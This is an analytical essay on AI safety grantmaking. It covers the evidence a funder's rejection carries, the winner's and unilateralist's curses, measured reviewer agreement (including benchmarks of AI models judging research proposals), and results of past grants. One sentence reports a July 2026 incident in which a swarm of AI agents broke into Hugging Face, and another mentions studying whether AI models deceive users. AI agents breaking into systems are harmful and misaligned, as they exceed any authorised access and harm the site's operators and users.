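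Karnofsky concluded that it is nearly impossible to find a promising idea that everyone ignores, though many ideas may get too little money. He treated efficiency as a matter of degree, measured by how much skill and effort a donor needs to do better than others, and he denied that all the good opportunities were taken. Luke Muehlhauser pointed out in *How efficient is the charitable market* that people who cited Karnofsky as proof that charity is an efficient market attributed to him a view he did not hold.

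Most of Karnofsky's evidence was about whole causes, but he also reported that GiveWell had struggled to find individual proposals that were complete, compelling and unfunded. He thought this was largely because people write full proposals only after a funder has shown strong interest. If so, excellent projects without a funder would rarely be written up, and failing to find proposals for them is weak evidence that the projects don't exist. Karnofsky still thought a less efficient system would have produced a few such proposals.

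Scott Alexander applied the argument to individual applicants in *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2022). He wrote that AI alignment research had so much cash that several rich funders would compete to fund any really good charity in the field. When such a charity asked him for money, he therefore wondered why no big foundation had funded it. The only explanation that counts heavily against the project is that experienced funders had refused it. The applicant might instead not have known that they existed, or might have asked everyone at once and kept him as a backup.

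He therefore asked the foundations what they thought of some applicants. If a proposal on global poverty and one on AI safety were equally good, he would pay for the poverty project himself and pass the other to the Long-Term Future Fund, which had offered to fund every good AI proposal he received. This made sense only while the fund had enough money, and by 2023 it was putting good grants on hold.

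The argument can also become unreliable when funders use it themselves. Some of Alexander's reviewers assumed that any capable applicant would also have applied to a better-suited fund. If that fund paid, the applicant didn't need Alexander's money, and if it refused, the project must be bad, so they advised him to refuse either way. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*, this reasoning prevented funding in some marginal cases. If two funds both reason this way, each can reject a project because it wrongly assumes the other has judged the project on its merits.

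### How far a refusal should lower an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Call a proposal strong if it deserves a grant and weak if it does not, and let

- a be the chance that a funder pays for a strong proposal it has reviewed,
- b be the chance that it pays for a weak one it has reviewed, and
- c be the share of proposals it turns away without a real review.

A strong proposal can fail because nobody reviews it, with probability c, or because someone reviews it and says no, with probability (1 − c)(1 − a). The same holds for a weak proposal, with b in place of a. The likelihood ratio of a refusal, which is how probable it is for a strong proposal compared with a weak one, is therefore

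[c + (1 − c)(1 − a)] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − b)].

The odds that a proposal is strong after a refusal are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If a fifth of all proposals are strong, the odds before a refusal are 1 to 4, or 0.25.

| Funder | a | b | c | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a refused proposal is strong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rich and careful | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.33 | 8% |
| Rich and careful, half the pile unreviewed | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 15% |
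| Poor | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.86 | 18% |

Suppose each funder receives 1,000 proposals, 200 of them strong. The rich, careful funder pays for 140 strong proposals and 80 weak ones, so it refuses 780, including only 60 strong ones. If it reviews only half of the proposals, it refuses 890, including 130 strong ones. The poor funder makes only 32 grants and refuses 968 proposals, including 172 strong ones.

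The poor funder is the best judge of the three. Strong proposals receive 28 of its 32 grants (88 per cent), compared with 64 per cent of the rich funder's. A grant from the poor funder is therefore good evidence for a project, but a refusal is almost no evidence against one.

The likelihood ratio can never be lower than 1 − (1 − c)a, where (1 − c)a is the share of all strong proposals that the funder pays for. If a funder pays for 14 per cent of strong proposals, a rejection cannot lower the odds that a proposal is strong by more than 14 per cent, however well the reviewers judge. For example, the nuclear donors made 12 grants from nearly 500 applications. If 100 of those applicants were strong and all 12 grants went to them, 88 of the other 488 were still strong, or 18 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent of all applicants.

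A refusal is therefore strong evidence against a proposal only when the funder has enough money and enough time to review proposals. Coefficient Giving's staff describe a situation like the middle row of the table, in which the funder has money to spare but nobody has time to assess some plausible proposals. The figures for a and b are invented. If real reviewers are less accurate than these figures assume, a and b are closer together and a refusal is even weaker evidence.

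The 20 per cent starting point is for a typical applicant, but a donor may know more about a particular one. Someone who has worked with the applicant for years might reasonably start at 60 per cent. The rich, careful funder's refusal would then lower the figure to 33 per cent, still above the 20 per cent for a stranger whom nobody has refused. In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Zvi Mowshowitz advises donors to give where they have such local knowledge, especially if outsiders find the work hard to understand.

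### Several refusals

Three refusals from rich, careful funders look like strong evidence against a proposal. If the funders judged independently, each refusal divides the odds that the proposal is strong by three, so the chance that it is strong falls from 20 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

Funders also talk to each other. Suppose each later funder has a chance s of copying an earlier refusal. A funder that copies has in effect not reviewed the proposal, so the likelihood ratio for a later funder's refusal has the same formula as before, with s in place of c.

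| Number of refusals | Funders judge independently | Even chance of copying | Later funders always copy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| 3 | 1% | 4% | 8% |

Funders can make the same mistake without copying one another. Alexander found that most applicants wrote terrible applications, and some used nearly all their space to explain why a problem was bad and only a sentence or two to describe their solution. A capable team that writes this badly may be rejected by every funder that relies on written applications, so ten rejections may all reflect one fault. Shared reviewers and donors have a similar effect, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* shows that some of the field's funders pay for one another's grants.

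Approval spreads in the same way. Linch Zhang, who reviewed grants part-time for the Long-Term Future Fund, writes in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023) that several donors told a colleague they had paid for projects because they were confident the fund would, and they could do it faster. The colleague found that the fund had already rejected some of them.

One refusal from a funder that knows a project well can matter more than several from strangers. Alexander's biology reviewers recommended a team whose science looked sound. A friend who invests in start-ups asked why the incubator that had backed the team was not paying this time, since it was known for funding its teams well. He also noticed that an impressive executive no longer appeared in the team's recent reports, and he suspected that the incubator had lost faith in the team. In the model's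 terms, c was close to zero because the incubator had money, and a was high because it had almost certainly reviewed the work.

### Refusals that concern something else

A foundation that cannot legally pay for lobbying will refuse both strong and weak lobbying groups. Such a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the estimate. The same is true when a funder has excluded a whole subject, as Good Ventures did, or makes no grants as small as the one requested. If an outsider doesn't know the reason, proposals refused on such grounds belong in c with the unread ones.

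"Poor fit" is harder to interpret. It can mean that a project falls outside the funder's remit, which is no evidence against it. But Zhang wrote in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022) that when reviewers seriously consider a project and turn it down, it is usually because they doubt the applicant suits it. Such a rejection counts against the proposal, but much less against the idea behind it.

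Suppose half of all ideas are good and, independently, 40 per cent of teams suit their idea, so a fifth of proposals have both a good idea and a suitable team. When the rich, careful funder rejects a proposal, the chance that it has both falls from 20 to 8 per cent, the chance that the team is suitable falls from 40 to 31 per cent, and the chance that the idea is good falls only from 50 to 42 per cent. So a different team with the same idea should still apply. Zhang gave similar advice, and thought people were often wrong to conclude from others' rejections that the fund did not support a subject.

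Many projects have no grant because nobody applied for one. Whether that counts against them depends on who applies. If 20 per cent of all projects are strong, and 80 per cent of strong projects apply somewhere but only half of weak ones do, a project that never applied has a 9 per cent chance of being strong. But people with the strongest ideas may have good jobs and little reason to look for a grant. If only 30 per cent of strong projects apply, compared with 60 per cent of weak ones, a project that never applied has a 30 per cent chance of being strong. Alexander thought that attracting such people was one of the best reasons to start a small grants programme, since some of his applicants would not otherwise have approached any funder.

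### The winner's curse

In an auction for something whose value nobody knows exactly, the bidder with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is probably too high. Economists call this the winner's curse.

Donors face the same problem. Suppose five donors each estimate the value of a project that would do 2 points of good per dollar, and their errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the five estimates will average about 3.2 points, or about 3.5 with ten donors. None of the donors is biased, but the one who funds the project will usually be the one who overestimated it most.

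In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman explains why this matters for a donor who wants to make a difference. If other funders could also pay for a project, the donor's money changes the outcome only when none of them wanted to. The donor should therefore ask what the project is worth given that everyone else has declined. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, write the correction as

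P(V | win) = P(win | V) × P(V) / P(win),

where V is the project's true value and "win" means that this donor's decision settles whether it goes ahead.

Suppose that projects are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that each funder's error also has a standard deviation of 1. A donor who estimates a project at 1 and knows nothing else should expect it to be worth 0.5, because a high estimate is usually partly luck. If one equally informed funder has estimated it below zero, the expected value drops to about 0.06. If four such funders have, it drops to about −0.5, and the donor should not fund it. But if the four funders never read the proposal, the expected value is still 0.5.

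Other funders may also have information that a newcomer cannot get from the application. Zhang gave anonymised examples from the Long-Term Future Fund and other funders. An academic described a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was common there. Another applicant had produced no results from an earlier grant and given no explanation. In other cases, reviewers found credible evidence of faked data, plagiarism or broken contracts. Perhaps the most common of Zhang's examples was an earlier grant that had led to mediocre work.

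Zhang chose these cases partly because they show what can go wrong. Most rejections happened because reviewers did not expect the results to justify the cost. He also described an applicant whose history worried him slightly. Another funder paid before he had finished checking, apparently without investigating the same worries, and he later became fairly sure that none of them had come true. If everyone had waited for him, a good project would have been delayed unnecessarily.

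### The unilateralist's curse

Some projects can do more harm than wasting the donor's money. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider cases where any one of several people can act alone and everyone must live with the result. In the mid-nineteenth century, many Australians could have introduced wild rabbits, but almost nobody did. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin brought in a dozen or two, expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

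In the model, each person wants to help everyone, makes an unbiased estimate of the project's value, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that the error is below x, N people will carry out a harmful project of value V with probability

1 − F(−V)^N.

If a project is worth −1 and errors in judging its value have a standard deviation of 1, a single funder would fund it 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one funder does so rises to about 50 per cent with four funders and 82 per cent with ten. Harmful projects are therefore more likely to go ahead when there are more funders, even if every funder means well and judges as accurately as before.

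Funders can compensate by requiring a higher estimate of a project's value before they act alone. If projects are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two funders should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four should each require about 1. With four funders, this threshold cuts the chance that someone pays for the harmful project from 50 to 9 per cent. It lowers the chance that someone pays for a good project worth +1 only from almost 100 to 94 per cent.

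People rarely have such exact numbers, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest sharing information, voting, or acting only if a majority of those able to act would probably approve. A donor who treated funders' decisions as votes would have to be careful not to count a rejection as a vote against the proposal when the funder had no money left.

The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one person can block a project. If each of five funders could veto a good project worth +1, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one would. A shared blacklist that any funder could add to would have this flaw, and could keep good applicants out of the whole field.

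### When to worry about acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with the same access presumably would not have. But they reply that people may remember such successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

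*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that pressures to conform are still strong because people who dissent risk losing friends, promotions and funding, and that a general rule against acting alone would slow progress further. It favors discussing the specific harm a project might do. This is a fair objection to a blanket rule, but a weaker one to caution from donors who face no such pressure. Unlike a grantmaker at a large foundation, a wealthy individual can fund a risky project in an afternoon without colleagues' approval.

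Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the curse matters most where nobody will catch a mistake, as with rare but extreme harms, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong thinks future AI belongs to all three categories. By contrast, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because many later tests exist to catch the dangers.

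By that test, a donor can worry less about funding a study of whether an AI model deceives its users, since a bad study mostly wastes money. A project that would publish methods for altering pathogens needs much more care, because nobody can withdraw the information later.

The distribution of results matters too. In a reply to Zhang, someone at Manifund compared two sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing, so funding all 100 produces a total of +600. In the second, two are worth +1,000 each, three are worth −1,000 each and the rest are worth nothing, so the total is −1,000. The writer guessed that reality is more like the first set, because the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm and often look unimpressive at the start. Another commenter warned that donors, unlike investors in start-ups,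 can lose far more than they put in.

Another reply, from a commenter in the forum discussion *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, is that the curse covers only one kind of error. Scattered funders will support some projects that nobody should fund, but a single central funder will miss some good ones. The commenter saw no obvious way to tell which error is larger. For projects whose worst outcome is a wasted grant, failing to fund a very good one is probably the worse mistake. That is much less clear when a failure could hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

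### What to ask about a refusal

An applicant should find out how far the proposal got. Zhang thought that reviewers should rarely spend time on detailed feedback, because they could use that time to find or support better projects. But a funder may still answer a few short questions:

- Did anyone review the full proposal?
- Would you have paid for it with a larger budget?
- Were your doubts about the idea, the plan or the people?
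- What would have to change for you to reconsider?

If the reviewers' only objection was a lack of money, the applicant should show the rejection to other donors. If the reviewers doubted the team, the applicant would do better to find a partner with the missing skills than to send the same proposal elsewhere.

Stein-Perlman thinks the best remedy for the winner's curse is for a donor to ask the applicant which funders have rejected the project, and then ask those funders directly. But funders cannot always share what they know, and Zhang lists several reasons they stay silent. Some information is private, and applicants might stay away from a fund if they expected it to spread criticism of them. A public rejection could also lead other funders to reject the project without evaluating it. Sometimes the funder now considering the project never asks.

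It also helps to ask whether each funder judged the proposal independently, and why those with plenty of money turned it down. In *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*, Carl Shulman argues that small donors can do better than large ones mainly where some barrier has kept the large ones away. The barrier could be tax rules, a risk to the large funder's reputation or a lack of staff time. If nobody can name one, the large funders probably considered the project and did not think it was good enough.

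Funders could make these checks easier. After Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog) listed four reasons why good groups still lack money, a reader suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which one applied to each applicant. A participant in *Discussion about AI safety funding FB transcript* proposed a trusted third party who would know about every rejected proposal. A cautious donor could ask this person about a project and be introduced to the funders who had declined it. The details would stay private, and the donor would still decide, so no single funder could veto a project.

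Even a one-line answer about whether anyone reviewed a proposal can help a donor. If a rich, careful funder leaves half the proposals it receives unreviewed, a proposal it has refused has a 15 per cent chance of being strong. That chance goes back up to 20 per cent if the donor learns that nobody reviewed the proposal, and falls to 8 per cent if the donor learns that someone did.

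## How well reviewers tell strong proposals from weak ones

The rich, careful funder in the earlier table paid for 70 per cent of the strong proposals it reviewed and 10 per cent of the weak ones. Those figures were invented, and real reviewers may be less accurate.

### Researchers comparing AI safety proposals

The most direct evidence on AI safety comes from a test for AI models that used human judgements as a comparison. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for experimental safety research, three for each of 45 research questions. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field.

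Four researchers scored the three proposals on each question from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could therefore check each researcher's preferences against those of the two people in the other pair. The schedule allowed about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four minutes to discuss it.

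| Judgements compared | Agreement on the better proposal |
|---|---:|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Discussion alone did not raise agreement. Agreement improved only where a researcher was strongly confident, which was true of 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. The 83 per cent figure comes from fewer than 20 comparisons.

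For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion with a partner and scored at least 2 points apart. They also capped how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Many pairs combined proposals on different questions, so often no other researcher had scored both. They therefore estimated agreement by drawing a score for each proposal at random from those given by the other pair of researchers. The higher-scoring proposal matched the first researcher's choice 77 per cent of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

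The 77 per cent figure therefore comes from clear cases, chosen because someone was sure of the answer, whereas a funder also has to decide on all the others.

Real applications may be easier to judge. One AI model wrote all the proposals, and the best survived several rounds of selection, so they were probably more alike than real applications usually are. The researchers also knew nothing about who would do the work, whereas an investigator at Coefficient Giving talks to the applicant. The 53 per cent figure is a better guide to how well a busy reviewer judges a written proposal after skimming it.

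Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases one of them had misread the proposal, in 6 per cent both found it confusing, and in 9 per cent one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time and clearer writing could remove many of these disagreements. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new settings, and a small experiment might sometimes settle these. In 21 per cent, the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success, which more reading would not settle.

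### From agreement to accuracy

Two thermometers that both read 2 degrees too high agree perfectly. Reviewers can likewise agree because they are right or because they make the same mistake. If each picks the better of two proposals with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

An agreement rate of 53 per cent then implies that q is about 62 per cent. If the reviewers share some mistakes, q could be lower.

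The 92 clear pairs give a higher estimate of reviewers' accuracy. If the chosen answers were always right, the other researchers picked the better proposal 77 per cent of the time. If both sides made independent mistakes equally often, each side was right about 87 per cent of the time.

To see what this means for a rejection, suppose a funder reads 1,000 proposals, 200 of them strong, and pays for the 220 with the highest scores. Each score is the proposal's true quality plus a random error that follows a bell curve.

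| Chance of scoring a strong proposal above a weak one | Strong proposals funded | Weak proposals funded | Chance that a refused proposal is strong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 140 | 80 | 8% |
| 77% | 100 | 120 | 13% |
| 62% | 66 | 154 | 17% |
| 54% | 51 | 169 | 19% |

The first row repeats the example of the rich, careful funder. In the third row, the funder has plenty of money and has read every proposal, yet its refusal only slightly lowers the chance that a proposal is strong, from 20 to 17 per cent. Its approval is also weak evidence, because only 30 per cent of its grants go to strong proposals.

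The 62 per cent is probably too low for telling a strong proposal from a weak one, which should be easier than comparing all pairs, many of them of similar quality. A quick reading by one researcher may therefore fall between the second and third rows, while a long investigation could be much more accurate. The last row uses a figure from American medical research.

### AI models as judges

Even if people find it hard to tell strong proposals from weak ones, an AI model might save them time by removing the worst. Claude Fable 5, the best model that Baig and colleagues tested, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, give or take about 10 percentage points. None of the other models did clearly better than chance. The models had no discussion stage, so the fair comparison is between a model working alone and researchers who had talked to a colleague.

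Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. That implies it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. On those pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more closely, even though they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

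A funder could hide the wording of its call for proposals from a model and show it each pair of proposals in both orders. Teaching the model the funder's taste would be harder. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of researchers' preferences, the models often adopted crude rules, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. Applicants could learn to exploit such rules.

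Models that did well on other work did not seem to do much better on this test. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. The lowest score of any model was about 41 per cent. With only 92 pairs, a score below 50 per cent could be bad luck, or it could mean that the model consistently favours something the researchers dislike. The test can't show whether a model or the ten researchers have better judgement, because a model with better judgement would also lose marks for disagreeing with them.

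A narrower task is to check whether a planned experiment could test its hypothesis. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 1,099 research plans, without their results, from papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. It used the conference reviewers' ratings to label 641 plans as sound and 458 as weak, leaving out unclear cases, and then had twelve AI models judge the plans.

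With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 92 per cent of the sound plans and 74 per cent of the weak ones. With a stricter prompt, which told them to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 36 per cent of the sound plans and 20 per cent of the weak ones. GPT-5.4 was among the better judges with the ordinary prompt but rejected every plan with the stricter one.

Suppose a funder used such models on 1,000 applications, 200 of them sound:

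| Prompt | Sound applications kept | Weak applications kept | Sound applications lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 184 | 592 | 16 |
| Strict | 72 | 159 | 128 |

Screening with the ordinary prompt cuts the reading by less than a quarter. The strict prompt cuts it by more than three quarters, but rejects nearly two thirds of the sound applications before anyone has read them. An applicant rejected this way would learn very little about the proposal.

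The conference reviewers had seen full papers with results, so their ratings may reflect information the models did not have. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans without seeing results. The models still approved 65 per cent of the plans these researchers judged weak. All the models in the study are older than Fable 5, and newer ones may do better. But a funder needs to know more than whether a plan is sound, because a sound experiment can answer an unimportant question.

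Models do much better when they can see results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and let them choose one experiment after another, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the best human expert's score with less than half the computing and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The margin of error was wide, but even its lower end favoured the model.

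This suggests a different use for AI in grantmaking. When a proposal is to train models in a new way, a funder could pay for an AI agent to run a small version first and give reviewers the result. That could settle some disagreements about whether the technique would work. It wouldn't help with proposals to advise legislators or start an organisation.

### Disagreement at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

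In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants, two groups of reviewers recommended very different amounts for some of the same organisations. The freedom track's three reviewers recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, which supports research on intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, while the main track's six reviewers recommended $12,000. For SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, the main track's reviewers recommended $1,423,000 and the freedom track's recommended $77,000.

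These cases are extreme but not isolated. Both tracks put money into 46 of the 88 entries in the fund's table. In 19 of those, one track recommended at least five times as much as the other.

These sums are not independent ratings. Under the S-process, reviewers in effect take turns funding the best remaining opportunity, so one track's grant reduces the need for another's. Suppose reviewers in both tracks think a project deserves $1 million, but it comes first on one track's list and fifth on the other's. The first track may have paid the full amount before the second gets to it. The table would then show $1 million from the first track and nothing from the second, although reviewers in both approved of the project.

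The freedom reviewers also had larger budgets. They directed an average of about $4.7 million each, compared with about $2.5 million for the main track's reviewers, so they could afford larger grants for projects that both groups liked equally. Their remit was different too, though reviewers often supported work outside their own track. Reviewers also talked to each other and adjusted their numbers during the round, which could have brought their opinions closer or led them to divide the projects between them.

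The table also leaves out the applications that every reviewer turned down. If the reviewers agreed about most of those, the table understates how much they agreed. The value curves that reviewers drew before the software divided the money would be better evidence, especially the first versions, which they drew before the discussions.

Still, without the freedom track, PIBBSS might have received very little, unless the main reviewers had recommended more to compensate. A donor who heard only that the main track had recommended $12,000 would have had a poor idea of what the other reviewers thought of PIBBSS.

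### Agreement between reviewers in science

Public science funders have far more data. Researchers often measure the reliability of scores with the intraclass correlation, r, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from the reviewers or the circumstances of the review. A value of 0.75 or more usually counts as good.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, report that earlier studies found single-reviewer values of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at Austria's FWF. A Norwegian funder reached only 0.29 even after trying to improve agreement among reviewers.

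These values can be compared with those for AI safety proposals. If scores follow a bell curve, two reviewers agree on which of two random applications is better with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the angle in radians. A reliability of 0.26 gives 58 per cent, and the American range gives 55 to 62 per cent. The AI safety researchers' first readings, at 53 per cent, were only slightly worse than this. A reliability of 0.75 would give 77 per cent.

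Averaging more reviewers helps. The reliability of an average of k scores is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

so with an r of 0.26, five reviewers together reach 0.64. To reach 0.75 at the values in the earlier studies, a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application. AI safety has perhaps 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers, so no funder could do that for every proposal.

Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders and found reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. The reliabilities are probably this high because they describe the average of nearly five reviews per application. Differences in how harsh reviewers were explained only about 3 per cent of the disagreement. About 24 per cent arose because some applications divided reviewers more than others, and the model left more than half unexplained. Correcting for each reviewer's usual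 severity would therefore do little to reduce disagreement.

Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members, contrary to what Hesselberg and colleagues expected. Reviewers of the same gender disagreed slightly less. Neither result shows who was more accurate, because experts may notice real problems that others miss, and similar people may make the same mistakes.

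### Whether good scores predict good results

In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested reviewers' accuracy by comparing scores with later results for more than 130,000 grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most public medical research in the United States. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that, in their study, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 19 per cent fewer high-impact publications and 14 per cent fewer patents that built on the work.

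Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of those grants had scores that would no longer win funding. They reanalysed the 102,740 that had scored in the best 20 per cent, where the NIH's cut-off usually falls. Scores explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. When a grant from the more cited half was compared with one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score 54 per cent of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17 per cent produced no citations.

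The two findings are compatible because Li and Agha included weaker grants, which reviewers could more easily tell from the rest, while Fang and colleagues looked only at grants that reviewers had scored in the best 20 per cent. Even within that group, grants in the top 2 per cent did better than the others. This may show that reviewers can spot exceptional work, or that well-known scientists attract both high scores and citations.

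A large average difference can also predict little about a single grant. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, grants at the 15th percentile averaged about 96 fewer citations than those at the 5th, where scores were better. That gap is large next to the median of about 128 citations, but the standard deviation among grants with similar scores was about 600. An agency that makes thousands of grants could therefore gain from following the scores, while an applicant who just missed the cut-off would learn almost nothing from the result.

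Even the average difference may be partly due to timing. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, and as money became tighter, newer grants needed better scores to be funded. Newer grants would therefore have had both better scores and more citations, even if reviewers had no skill.

Both studies followed only funded applications, so they cannot show how often reviewers rejected excellent work. They probably also understate how well reviewers recognise very poor work, because most of it was never funded.

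Reviewers seem to agree more about what to reject than about what to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. Chance alone would produce some of this gap. If two reviewers each approve a fifth of applications at random, one reviewer's rejection will match the other's 80 per cent of the time, and an approval only 20 per cent. Agreement on the top applications was higher than that 20 per cent, which suggests some real agreement, but not much.

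An early rejection for an obvious flaw is therefore more informative than a near miss. If a proposal fails because its experiment can't answer its question, other competent reviewers will probably notice the flaw too. If a proposal ranks 45th when there is money for only 40, a second panel could easily have ranked it 35th.

### Drawing lots

Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers identify the best 20 per cent of applications and then choose among them at random or according to the agency's priorities. *Research Funding* argues for such a modified lottery, and New Zealand's Health Research Council was using a lottery for its Explorer Grants by 2016.

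A lottery saves the time that reviewers would spend ranking applications they can barely tell apart. It also makes a rejection easier to interpret, because a proposal that reached the draw has passed review, and losing the draw is no evidence against it. Another donor could fund it with more confidence than if reviewers had ranked it just below the funding cutoff.

But poor ranking can still be worth the effort when a few projects matter far more than the rest. Suppose a funder can pay for ten of 20 shortlisted projects, one of which would do 100 points of good and the others 1 point each. A lottery would include the best project half the time and do 59.5 points of good on average. Reviewers who put that project in their top ten 60 per cent of the time would raise the average to 69.4, about a sixth more.

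In work on existential risk, a few projects may well be worth far more than the rest, since a new METR would be worth many ordinary grants. A lottery also needs some way to screen out projects that could do serious harm, because a random draw could fund a project that one reviewer had good reason to think dangerous. The case for a lottery is therefore strongest for small, safe grants, such as salaries for newcomers, where no reviewer has a strong reason to prefer one applicant over another.

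### Small fields where reviewers know the applicants

The NIH results come from experienced panels judging established scientists, with success measured by outcomes that anyone can count. Reviewers of AI safety or biosecurity proposals often judge people with short records and plans that may be useful only if a particular danger appears. They may be worse than NIH panels at predicting results, and they will find it harder to learn from their mistakes, since nobody can observe how much a project lowered the risk of extinction.

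Grantmakers may also have better information. In a small field, a grantmaker can ask a former supervisor about an applicant, or may know that an earlier grant produced nothing. Linch Zhang's examples of rejected applicants included people who had faked data or broken contracts, which no reader could have learned from the proposal. The AI safety researchers who scored anonymous, AI-written plans had no such information. A rejection based on such a fact deserves much more weight than one based on a low score for the written plan.

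Personal knowledge of applicants can also mislead reviewers. Reviewers who trained together and read the same forums may share an opinion of an applicant that only one of them has checked. They may be too generous to friends and too doubtful of strangers, as AI safety employers seem to be when they rely on colleagues' recommendations.

How well reviewers can choose also depends on where the cut-off falls. Fang and colleagues found that reviewers had almost no ability to rank grants within the best 20 per cent. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted about 37 per cent of applications in 2022 and early 2023, so its cut-off fell lower, where flaws may be easier to see. The donors who made 12 nuclear grants from nearly 500 applications had to choose among the very best, and the medical evidence suggests that many of their choices could have gone the other way.

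## What became of funded and rejected projects

If reviewers choose badly, the projects themselves should eventually show it. Funders do point to results, but mostly to those of their best grants.

### Successes chosen in hindsight

Coefficient Giving often cites its $250,000 grant to the student project that became MATS. Berger dates the grant to 2019. By the second group of trainees, the funder was giving much more. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists three further grants worth $1,008,127, and the only earlier support it mentions dates from November 2021. MATS has since trained 446 people, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. About 80 per cent of them now work in AI safety or security, and about 10 per cent have co-founded start-ups in the field, including Apollo Research.

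Some of these people would have entered the field anyway, though nobody knows how many. In summer 2026 MATS made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants, so it could pick people who already had good prospects. If 80 per cent of the 446 (about 360 people) are in the field, and 60 per cent of the 446 (about 270) would have been there without MATS, the programme added about 90 people.

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies. The most commonly named benefits were better research or technical skills (32 people) and a stronger CV (30). MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper limit on the program's effect.

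Redwood Research is another of Coefficient's early bets. Smith reported that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main groups to analyse the breach. Berger told him that the early bets had "aged really well" and that groups like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. OpenAI's choice is good evidence that Redwood has skills that are hard to find elsewhere, but weaker evidence of how much Redwood has reduced the danger from AI.

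The early grant to OpenAI is much more contested. In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) committed $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from the work the grant funded. A critic can argue that it gave money and respectability to a company that went on to speed up AI development, though OpenAI's backers had announced pledges of $1 billion in 2015, so the company might have grown just as fast without the grant. It is even harder to tell whether the board seat made OpenAI safer, because nobody can observe what the board would have done without Karnofsky.

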